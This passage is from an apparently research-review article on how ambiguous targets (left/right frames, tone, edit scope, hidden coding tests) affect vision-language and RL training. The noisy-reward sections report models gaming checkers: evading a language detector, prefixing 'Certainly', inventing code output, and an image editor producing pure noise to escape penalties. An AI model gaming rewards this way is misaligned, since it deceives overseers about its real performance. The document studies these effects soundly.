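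Even with a rule that accepted both frames, annotators disagreed about some captions. Liu and colleagues examined 100 of these and attributed about 30 to annotation errors. The rest were ambiguous, and a majority vote would not settle them. The relations that caused the most disagreement included "in front of" and "at the side of", which can depend on how an object is turned, but also "near" and "close to", which are vague in any frame. The final dataset leaves out about 14% of the captions, mostly or entirely because too few annotators agreed with the original label. Two new annotators then matched 95.4% of the labels in a sample of what remained. The resulting test is reliable, but the disputed captions were removed without being settled.

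### What altered captions taught the models

Kamath and colleagues tested whether hard negatives teach a model to recognize when a change of wording changes the meaning, or only to detect that the wording has changed. Each of their 56,191 test items has an image and three captions: the original, a false alteration and a true rewording. In "cutting board next to pan", for example, "next to" becomes "far from" in the false version and "near" in the true one. About half of the items swap words or phrases within the caption instead. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door" in the false version and "the open door and the crouched cat" in the true one.

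Earlier tests asked only whether the original scored higher than the false caption, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The stricter test requires both true captions to score higher, which lowers the guessing rate to 33%. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often the false caption landed between the two true ones, a sign that the model treats captions with the same meaning differently. These are the results, in percent, for the items that replace a word:

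| Model | Original beats false caption | Both true captions beat it | False caption lands between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| CLIP with new hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP with new hard negatives and true rewordings | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

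SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP trained with hard negatives, which are false captions made by replacing a single word or phrase. DAC-LLM scored 26 points higher than CLIP on the older test but only 2 points higher on the stricter one. SVLC scored 15 points higher than CLIP on the older test and 2 points lower on the stricter one. DAC-LLM gave true rewordings an average score of 0.131, slightly below the 0.134 it gave false captions. It also gave the original captions a score of 0.160, much lower than CLIP's 0.234.

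The harm was uneven. Kamath and colleagues compared seven existing models with CLIP on two kinds of alteration. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the false caption landed between the true ones more often than it did with CLIP, but accuracy on the stricter test rose in 11. Hard negatives usually improved the models overall, though by much less than the older tests suggested.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the pattern to a gap in the training data, where every small edit makes the caption false. A model can therefore reduce its loss by learning to recognise captions that look edited and scoring them low, without checking them against the picture. If so, the sensitivity should spread to other kinds of edit, but the evidence for that is weak. Models trained on replaced words were only slightly more brittle than CLIP on swapped phrases (23.2% against 21.7%), and models trained on swaps were less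 brittle than CLIP on replacements. The last two models in the table are a better test because they have the same starting point and hard negatives. With true rewordings added to the training data, the false caption scored between the true ones less often, but the change lowered the score on the older test by 5 points.

Peleg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 on a newer test with more varied rewordings. DAC-LLM scored 54% on the test's word replacements and CLIP scored 70%, although DAC-LLM had led 89% to 80% on the previous version, which had no rewordings. When they added the parts of their own method one at a time, a hard negative alone improved only the older score. The newer score rose after they gave each image several true captions and added a loss that draws together two orderings of the same sentences.

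None of the items in Kamath and colleagues' test changes "left" to "right". The closest are 1,057 items that replace "behind" with "to the rear of", as in "van behind truck". Even that rewording can change the meaning, since a van on the far side of a truck seen from the side is behind it for the viewer but not at its rear. The shortcut may also matter less for left and right. Both words are ordinary English, and Hoehing and colleagues point out that the two relations are about equally common, so the text gives little clue about which caption was altered. A model has to use the picture, and that is where a mixture of frames would cause errors.

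Hard negatives can also penalise too little. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one false detail to each of a set of short, correct captions, so that "a dog" might become "a dog on a skateboard". On their main set of COCO images, CLIP preferred the correct caption in only 34% of cases, and in 28% when the false detail was a relation. NegCLIP reached 54% and 46%. A model they trained on separate parts of captions, each paired with an altered version, reached 76% and 79%. Kargi and colleagues checked the altered test captions by hand and discarded any that were true or ambiguous, but they filtered the training ones automatically. The language model that wrote them was given only the captions, so it could not take into account which way a person in the picture was facing.

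### Contrastive pairs in a single frame

Hoehing and colleagues showed that contrastive training can teach left and right if the training pairs are built for that purpose. They generated pictures of 867 kinds of things, pasted them two at a time onto a background, and made a second version of each picture with the positions reversed. One picture might show a car to the left of a policeman, and its partner a policeman to the left of a car. They put both pictures and their captions in the same batch. Each caption is correct for one picture and wrong for the other, so a model gains nothing by detecting edited text.

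The generated captions consistently describe positions in the picture, so "left" is always the viewer's left, whichever way the policeman faces. The test captions also use the viewer's frame, according to Hoehing and colleagues. After training, accuracy rose from 49% to 57% on "left" and 56% on "right". The gain is modest, partly because many of the test captions confuse even people. The average similarity between "left" and "right" captions fell from 0.99 to 0.59, but the similarity between two random nouns fell further, from 0.79 to 0.17. Much of the change therefore came from the vectors spreading out in general.

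NegCLIP, which was trained on altered captions of real photographs, stayed at 50% on the same test. This is consistent with conflicting frames cancelling out, but NegCLIP may just have seen very few captions about left and right. Hoehing and colleagues list the annotator's viewpoint among three causes of CLIP's failure. They did not train a model on the same pictures with mixed frames, so their result doesn't show how much the consistent frame contributed.

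Rel3D supports using matched pairs when the frame of reference is known. Workers arranged a scene in which a spatial relation held, then moved or turned one object just enough to make the relation false. Goyal and colleagues treat "left of" in the viewer's frame and "left of" in the object's frame as two separate relations, so it is always clear which relation a penalty on the second scene concerns. Models trained on these pairs outperformed models trained on unpaired scenes, using about a quarter as much data.

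### Questions from another viewpoint

A model that has learned one frame of reference may still need to answer in another. Lee and colleagues designed a test that separates the effect of an ambiguous question from an inability to change viewpoint. Their images show a ball at one of 36 positions around an object with a clear front, such as a car, while a woman stands nearby. Each question, such as whether the ball is to the left of the car, has four versions. One specifies no viewpoint, and the other three specify the camera's, the woman's and the car's.

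The models date from 2024 or earlier. When the question named no viewpoint, six of the nine clearly favoured the camera's. GPT-4o did so even in Tamil and Hausa, where it assigned directions to an object as English speakers do, reversing the viewer's front and back but not left and right. Tamil speakers usually reverse both pairs, and Hausa speakers usually reverse neither. When the question removed the ambiguity by naming the woman's or the car's viewpoint, accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing.

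Models that score 50% may be guessing, but a model that ignored the instruction and kept using the camera's frame would also score about 50%. The car always faces left or right in the picture, so its own left is a quarter-turn away from the camera's left, and the two frames give the same answer for about half of the ball's positions. Lee and colleagues found that naming a viewpoint generally brought the models' probabilities only marginally closer to it, which suggests that at least some of them kept using the camera's frame.

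Wang and colleagues, who developed the Allocentric Perceiver method, argue that such failures arise because training data rarely mark the frame of reference. They did not measure how often any training set does so, and their evidence is indirect. When they withheld the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 14.8% on questions from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.1% on questions from other viewpoints. The images evidently did not help the model answer the second kind of question. Unmarked frames could explain that, but so could an inability to tell which way a person is facing.

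In their tests, GPT-5-mini answered 61% of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint and 46% from other viewpoints, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and 42%. Guessing would score about 35% from the camera's viewpoint and 34% from others. Both models date from 2025, so later ones may do better. On questions about which things were on an object's own left, guessing would score 50%, but all twelve unaided models scored between 34% and 46%. Poor perception alone should leave a model near 50%. A habit of using the camera's left would push its score lower if most of the objects faced the camera, as they often do in photographs.

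Allocentric Perceiver performs the change of viewpoint outside the model. Separate programs estimate where things are in three dimensions and which way the reference object faces, then convert the positions into that object's frame and give them to the model as text. This raised average accuracy on questions from other viewpoints by 8 to 11 points for the four models tested. On questions about an object's left, InternVL2.5-38B's accuracy rose from 37% to 67%. Adding the image back to the coordinates changed the average by only about 1.5 points, so the image did little to mislead models that already had the correct coordinates. But the method both selects the frame and computes the geometry, so the gain doesn't show which of these the models had needed help with.

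### Telling the causes apart

A model can get left and right wrong because its training captions mixed frames of reference without marking them, because it represents space poorly, or because its loss penalised true captions. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

For geometry, that means fixing the frame and giving the model better spatial information. In Rel3D, a network given only the 2D bounding boxes of two objects judged 74% of relations correctly, and four models that were also given the picture did no better. With the objects' 3D positions, sizes and rotations, accuracy was 81%. It rose to 85% when the rotations were measured from each object's own front and top. People scored 94%. The frame was marked throughout, so unmarked frames cannot explain the 11-point gain. However, these figures are averages over 30 relations, only five of which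 depend on a frame.

Part of the spatial weakness may lie in CLIP's design. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove under simplifying assumptions that no model of this type can represent both the basic content of images and the spatial relations in them. Early in the proof, they show that the best vector for an image of two objects is a combination of the vectors for each object alone. A plain sum of those vectors is the same whichever object is on the left. If the proof carries over to real models, even perfect captions would not be enough to fix the weakness. The 57% that Hoehing and colleagues achieved shows that these models can still capture some information about position.

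To test the loss, the right comparison is to keep the images and hard negatives and add true rewordings of the captions, as Kamath and colleagues did. The rewordings would need to preserve the frame of reference as well as the general meaning, as "on the viewer's left" and "on the left of the picture" do.

The evidence on unmarked frames is weaker. Liu and colleagues first trained a model called ViLT to predict which frame a true caption used, then trained it to judge captions about left and right. Its accuracy at judging captions rose from 54% to 59%. Learning about frames may have helped, but the first stage also gave the model extra practice with captions about left and right, and the model remained poor at predicting the frame.

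A cleaner experiment would use pictures like those of Hoehing and colleagues, restricted to people and objects whose orientation is known. It would train four models: one on captions in the viewer's frame, one on captions in the landmark's frame, one on an unmarked mixture, and one on the same mixture with the frame named in each caption. If unmarked frames are the main cause, the model trained on the unmarked mixture should do much worse than the one trained on the marked mixture in cases where the frames conflict. If the main cause is geometry, the model trained only on the landmark's frame should do badly even though its captions are consistent. None of these studies made that comparison, although Rel3D records both the frame and each object's orientation.

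## Tone and scope in preference labels, rubrics and coding tests

Tone and scope are harder to pin down than left and right in a caption, where a researcher can list the two or three admissible readings. Tone is harder because a reply could have any number of readers, and scope because an instruction can usually be read a little more broadly or narrowly. The evidence on tone comes mostly from preference labels and rubrics, and the evidence on scope from image editing and coding tests.

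### Split votes on tone

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree when they compare two chatbot responses. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference, which was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

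Zhang and colleagues then sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. They drew up the list from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each to check that they applied the categories consistently.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | verbosity | 38% | 44% |
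| Response style | format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. In one underspecified task, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server in ordinary prose. In the other, it displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both responses are reasonable, so more careful annotators would not have settled which was better.

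The list has no category for tone. The closest is complexity, which covers responses written for readers with different backgrounds, such as two explanations of Schrödinger's cat. Naming the reader in the prompt would settle many of those disagreements. It would settle fewer disagreements about aesthetic taste, since two annotators can picture the same reader and still prefer different poems. An unstated frame therefore probably accounts for more disagreements than the roughly 20% in the first row, but the table doesn't show how many more. The samples are also small, so each figure could be off by several percentage points.

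For an example of tone, suppose someone asks a company's support chatbot, "I deleted a folder by accident. How do I get it back?" Reply A is "Ha, we've all been there! Hit Restore in Settings and you're golden." Reply B is "Open Settings and select Restore." A student who has lost holiday photos might find A friendly, but a lawyer who has lost a client's files might find it unprofessional.

Suppose that 60% of annotators picture the student and prefer A, while 40% picture the lawyer and prefer B. A panel of four would favour A 48% of the time, favour B 18% of the time and otherwise tie. If the designer drops the ties and uses the majority votes as labels, A wins 73% of the remaining comparisons instead of 60%, and the gap between the fitted rewards for A and B rises from 0.41 to 0.98. A policy that maximises this reward will write A to lawyers as well as students.

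Combining votes by majority is standard practice. Zhang and colleagues studied its effect on reward models by training some on the combined labels and others on every individual vote, then testing them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when annotators agree on a winner and close together when they split. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

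Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the size of the gap identifies pairs with strongly split votes, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Every reward model that gave each response a single score fell between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on the individual votes. In theory, training on every vote with a log loss preserves a 60/40 split, but that result assumes unlimited data. These models evidently couldn't predict which new prompts would divide people. Other reward models did learn to predict this to some extent. One that predicted a mean and a variance for each response's score reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another, which predicted how likely annotators were to give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

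### Judges on tone and on facts

LLM judges pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree on one. In MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 74% of the pairs where annotators disagreed, 73% of the pairs where they agreed on a winner, and 43% of the pairs where they agreed on a tie. If a rubric includes a criterion about tone, such a judge will therefore usually return a verdict, even when the criterion doesn't determine one.

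The evidence that LLM judges are less reliable on tone than on facts is mostly indirect. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and three people grade the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42 on whether an answer met the verifiable requirements of its task (88% of the correlation between two people) and 0.21 on whether the language was acceptable (58%).

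However, judges also did poorly on a factual question, whether an answer contained hallucinations (66% of the human level). Judges in this study seem to have done better when a criterion gave them something definite to check. Measuring agreement among the judges would not have revealed the problem, because on acceptable language they agreed with each other as much as people did, with a correlation of 0.36 in both cases. A panel of judges that all imagine the same reader could look just as trustworthy.

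A study of emotional support comes closer to measuring tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to annotate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice the helper gave and 0.69 for how much they encouraged the other person to say more. It was only 0.43 for whether the helper paraphrased to show understanding, and 0.29 for whether a response communicated an understanding of the person's feelings.

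Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median of 0.60 across all the questions, compared with 0.58 among the experts. Both kinds of agreement tended to be high or low on the same questions, so using an expert as the judge instead would not have helped much. On the less reliable questions, graders had to guess what the helper meant or how the other person felt, which a transcript doesn't record.

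Other studies fit this pattern. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour correlated with people's ratings at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. *BenGER* (2026), which tests answers to German legal problems, found that a judge agreed with human graders most on structured criteria and least on presentation and form. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), where the criteria were concrete requirements for software designs, agreement between a judge and a person (kappa 0.74) was almost the same as between two people (0.75). These studies used different tasks and statistics, so their results can't safely be compared with each other.

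Graders may disagree on tone because they imagine different readers or because they have different tastes. Researchers could test this by having graders assess the same replies with and without a named reader. If naming the reader raised agreement, imagining different readers was at least part of the cause. A tone requirement doesn't always identify the reader. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges, gives "polite" and "beginner-friendly" as examples of style requirements, but only "beginner-friendly" indicates who the text is for.

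### How far an edit should reach

Image editing is a good place to study scope because anyone can compare the original and edited pictures and see what changed. In *Editor's Choice*, Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ask whether most people given an instruction would pick out the same things to edit, and whether they would expect the same changes. The answer to both questions is yes for "Turn the toy green". It is no for making a dog look as if it has just come back from a long, rainy trip, since an editor could wet its fur, add an umbrella or put it in a bathtub.

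Before it is given the edit, their automatic grader labels each thing in the original picture as one to change, one to preserve or one where a change is optional. Without the optional label, the grader would have to treat every change as either required or wrong.

Human labels often combine two faults, doing too little and doing too much, in one score. For *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored how well image edits followed instructions, with one score covering accuracy, completeness and the absence of unprompted changes. If the instruction was to turn a brown chair red, a low score could mean that the chair is still brown or that the wall behind it has turned red as well.

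Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, give the two faults separate rewards. Their method, ARRO, works as follows:

1. The editing model makes 16 versions of an image from the same instruction.
2. An image-language model compares each version with the original. It lists requested changes that are missing ("unimplemented") and visible changes outside the instruction's scope ("unintended").
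3. A language model merges the lists from all 16 versions into two shared checklists, one for each fault.
4. The image-language model checks every version against both checklists.

Each version gets two rewards, the negative counts of its unimplemented changes and of its unintended changes. Training normalises each reward within the group, then adds them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

Chen and colleagues used this method to train FLUX.1 Kontext, an existing image editor. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 5.21 to 5.88 out of 10, and in a sample of 600 edits the amount of change outside the target area fell by 8.4%. When trained with only the penalty for unimplemented changes, the model edited too much and its score fell to 4.09. With the penalty for unintended changes alone, it learned to produce pure noise, in which the grader found no unintended changes, and scored about zero.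 Adding the two counts before normalising them gave a score of 4.35.

Most of the improvement in the benchmark score came from better instruction following. The subscore for following the prompt rose from 6.60 to 7.35, while the subscore for preserving everything else barely changed, from 8.36 to 8.31.

Chen and colleagues say that the image-language model's perception limits the quality of the reward, especially when instructions are ambiguous. In one failure they show, the trained model was told to "Include a delicious cake" and added one but removed the dish that was already there. The training data mostly avoids ambiguous instructions because a filter kept only those that named a single object and gave every detail needed for that type of edit. In their guidelines, they warn that vague instructions cause "false failures", because the grader can't tell where the intended change ends. Two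 people checked 565 items from the checklists and confirmed that 553 were visible in the images. That shows the grader could see changes, but not that it correctly judged which changes each instruction covered.

The weights matter when that boundary is unclear. Suppose the instruction is "make the chair red" and the picture shows a wooden chair with a grey cushion. Eight versions turn only the wood red, and eight turn the cushion red too. If the grader counts only the wood as "the chair", the red cushion is an unintended change, and the wood-only versions get an advantage of +1 on that reward, which becomes +0.7 after weighting. If the grader includes the cushion, the wood-only versions have an unimplemented change and get −1 on the other reward, which becomes −0.3.

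If the grader uses each reading half the time, the wood-only versions have an average advantage of +0.2, so the policy learns to make the narrower edit unless the grader uses the broader reading more than 70% of the time. This preference for narrower edits comes from a setting that applies to every instruction, whatever the user probably meant by "chair", although users may well prefer an editor that does too little to one that does too much.

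### Hidden tests in coding benchmarks

In coding, the grader's reading of an instruction can be built into a test that the model never sees. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of one request and the code from before it was resolved. Its change must pass hidden tests, which the project's contributors wrote to check their own solution. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version with 500 tasks, chosen after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699. The selection was meant to exclude tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

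Many problems survived that review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

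One flawed task is to make a diagram tool show Python type hints. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function called `nthroot_mod`, but its tests check all three problems that the original contributor fixed at once. Models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

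OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark's 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks.

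In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code and working environment. They could run the tests, read other files and look for patterns in how models had failed. After several independent investigations, a researcher read the summaries and decided whether the task was broken. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the task description, the tests and the original solution before looking at the automatic analysis. They rated how serious each problem was and sent disagreements for further review. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

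OpenAI sorted the problems into four main categories:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | the tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't give | correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | the prompt omits requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | correct solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | the tests check too little of the requested feature | incomplete solutions pass |
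| Misleading prompt | the prompt suggests the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | solutions that follow the prompt fail |

The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Much of the gap between the two totals may therefore come from tests that are too lenient, which has little to do with ambiguity. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed broken ones. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

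Both audits examined evaluations, and neither involved training a model on the flawed tasks. But reinforcement learning for coding uses the same kind of test as a reward, so similar flaws would penalize correct solutions. Suppose a policy makes eight correct attempts at the type-hint task. If none of them uses the name `get_annotation`, they all fail and there is no update. If one does, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, although all eight solve the problem equally well.

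Training on the `nthroot_mod` task would instead reward the policy for going beyond the request, because an attempt can pass only if it also fixes two problems that the user never mentioned. In image editing, the penalty for unintended changes discourages this behavior.

### What an agent can infer from context

People rarely spell out everything they want, and a competent programmer works out much of it from the surrounding code. An agent that needs every requirement in writing would be far less useful. On this view, a hidden test that penalises an agent for failing to infer a requirement measures a real skill, and using the test as a reward would teach it.

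This is a good argument when the context contains the answer. Suppose that every file reader in a project raises a `ValueError` when its input is invalid, and someone requests a new reader without mentioning errors. A hidden test that requires a `ValueError` is fair, because the project's conventions leave only one sensible choice. OpenAI's second audit did not count a task as broken just because its prompt was incomplete. Its investigator agents had access to each project so that they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from true underspecification.

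The argument fails for `get_annotation`. The original contributor introduced that name as part of the solution, so the model receives code written before the function existed. A programmer might infer from that code what the function should do or what style of name would fit, but even a more skilled one couldn't reliably work out the exact name.

The same distinction applies to tone. If the person who lost a folder has already mentioned a court deadline, a good chatbot should infer that a joke is out of place, so a penalty for joking is fair. But even the most capable chatbot can't tell whether the person is a student or a lawyer if they have written only that they deleted a folder.

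A model that satisfies a requirement may have seen the answer in training, so its success doesn't show that the requirement can be inferred. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task comes from. A better score on such tasks may therefore reflect better recall rather than better judgment about what users want.

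A competent person who lacks the context to interpret a request asks for it. Hidden tests give a model no chance to ask, and judges may penalise it for asking. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score responses to underspecified prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.9. They also examined the 50 prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. In six of the underspecified ones, a model had asked for clarification, and its response lost in five. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a policy trained on rewards like these would learn to guess the missing context instead of asking for it.

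## Whether unclear targets destabilise training or only slow it

Training can run smoothly and still teach a policy a bad habit, such as guessing missing context. People tend to call any disappointing run unstable, which confuses targets that make training unreliable with targets that consistently teach the wrong thing.

Learning is destabilised if at least one of these happens while the specification and the training settings stay the same:

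- accuracy reverses on every admissible reading, either falling back after a rise or dropping below its starting level
- the policy collapses onto a few outputs
- runs that differ only in their random seed end far apart.

Accuracy here means accuracy under a trusted check. The training reward is no substitute, because it can keep rising while accuracy falls.

When learning is only slow, accuracy lags behind that of a run with a perfect grader but approaches the same level. When learning is stable but wrong, every run settles smoothly on a reading the designer did not intend. For example, if a policy learns to use the viewer's left in every picture, its accuracy on the man's left falls while its accuracy on the viewer's left rises, and a second run would probably end the same way.

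Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning experiments in which researchers deliberately made some rewards incorrect on tasks with right answers, such as mathematics and programming. These errors represent noise or a faulty checker rather than ambiguity. The experiments show how incorrect rewards affect training, but not how often an ambiguous criterion produces them or what pattern they follow.

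### Random errors

To test whether the sign of J decides the outcome, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. A set of tests marked each program, and random draws then changed some of the marks before they reached the policy. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 new problems at the first attempt before training, and these shares afterwards:

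| J | Correct programs failed | Wrong programs passed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

When J was positive, noise slowed learning without reversing it. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ, as expected from the equation behind the experiment. It predicts faster early learning from a grader that fails correct programs than from one that passes wrong ones, at least when most programs are wrong.

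When J was below zero, accuracy fell as predicted, but much faster than J alone explains. By the same equation, a J of −0.1 should at first lower accuracy less than a tenth as fast as a perfect grader raises it. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives those answers no reward, which would lower J further. They tested only one setting below zero, so the experiment supports the boundary but provides little evidence about how fast accuracy falls beyond it.

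Large differences between runs are most likely when graders split evenly. Rad and colleagues compare the effect of sampling a few answers at a time to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The random fluctuations shrink in proportion to the square root of the group size, so they would be half as large with groups of 32 answers as with groups of eight. They also fade once one kind of answer has taken over. If half the graders take "left" to mean the man's left and half the viewer's, one run could drift towards the first reading and another towards the second. This prediction comes from the model, not from an experiment.

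### Errors that a policy can learn

A grader that always reads an ambiguous specification the same way makes systematic errors. A closer analogy is therefore the work of Egashira and colleagues, who trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberate faults. With a perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Marking correct answers wrong only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B started answering in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

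Passing wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, it passed almost everything by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy again levelled off. When the required word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero because the models wrote Python-like code and invented its output.

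Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what accompanies the rewarded feature, which they measured as the average advantage a perfect checker would give to answers with that feature. Common features with a negative average led to collapse, while common ones with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative average tended to disappear. The starting error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer passed fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

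A judge who consistently misreads a criterion also passes wrong answers, and whether this damages anything else may depend on what those answers have in common. For example, a judge who always imagines an elderly client will reward formal emails. If the policy's formal emails also tend to bury the request, the policy may learn to bury requests too.

Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to lift most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

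### The dispute over wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on right answers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker had missed a right answer in a different format. A fuller check, using language models and manual inspection, removed 16.4% of the dataset.

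On the 12,769 problems that remained, training on wrong labels gave 8.5% to 10.0% lower accuracy than training on right ones. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. When half were wrong, five modified training algorithms did no better overall than plain GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave one of them the true noise rate. Training on random numbers as labels was worse than training on either right or wrong labels, and left the model's accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training.

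Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance of wrong labels. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, results stayed close to those from training on correct labels in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were wrong.

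Part of the dispute is about which baseline to use. Zhu and Kang measure the loss against clean training, while a model "keeps its gains" if it stays well above its starting score. Even after training on nothing but wrong labels, their model scored slightly higher than the untrained one, provided it had only one attempt at each problem. The 1.5% loss at the lowest noise rate could also easily count as "close" to clean training.

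It also matters whether errors are random or consistent. Lv, Xie and colleagues reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) that models tolerated having 40% of rewards flipped at random. With such flips, right answers pass 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.2 on every problem. If 40% of problems have a wrong label instead, J is 1 on the other 60%, but a right answer always fails on the mislabelled ones. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of the fixed checkers that people use in practice.

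A wrong label does most harm if the policy can produce it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared two kinds of wrong label on 800 mathematics problems. One was text that the model was unlikely ever to write, so that every answer failed and there was no update. The other was a wrong answer that the model had just given. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 24.8 on six tests. After training, it averaged:

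| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model was unlikely to give | Answers the model had given |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

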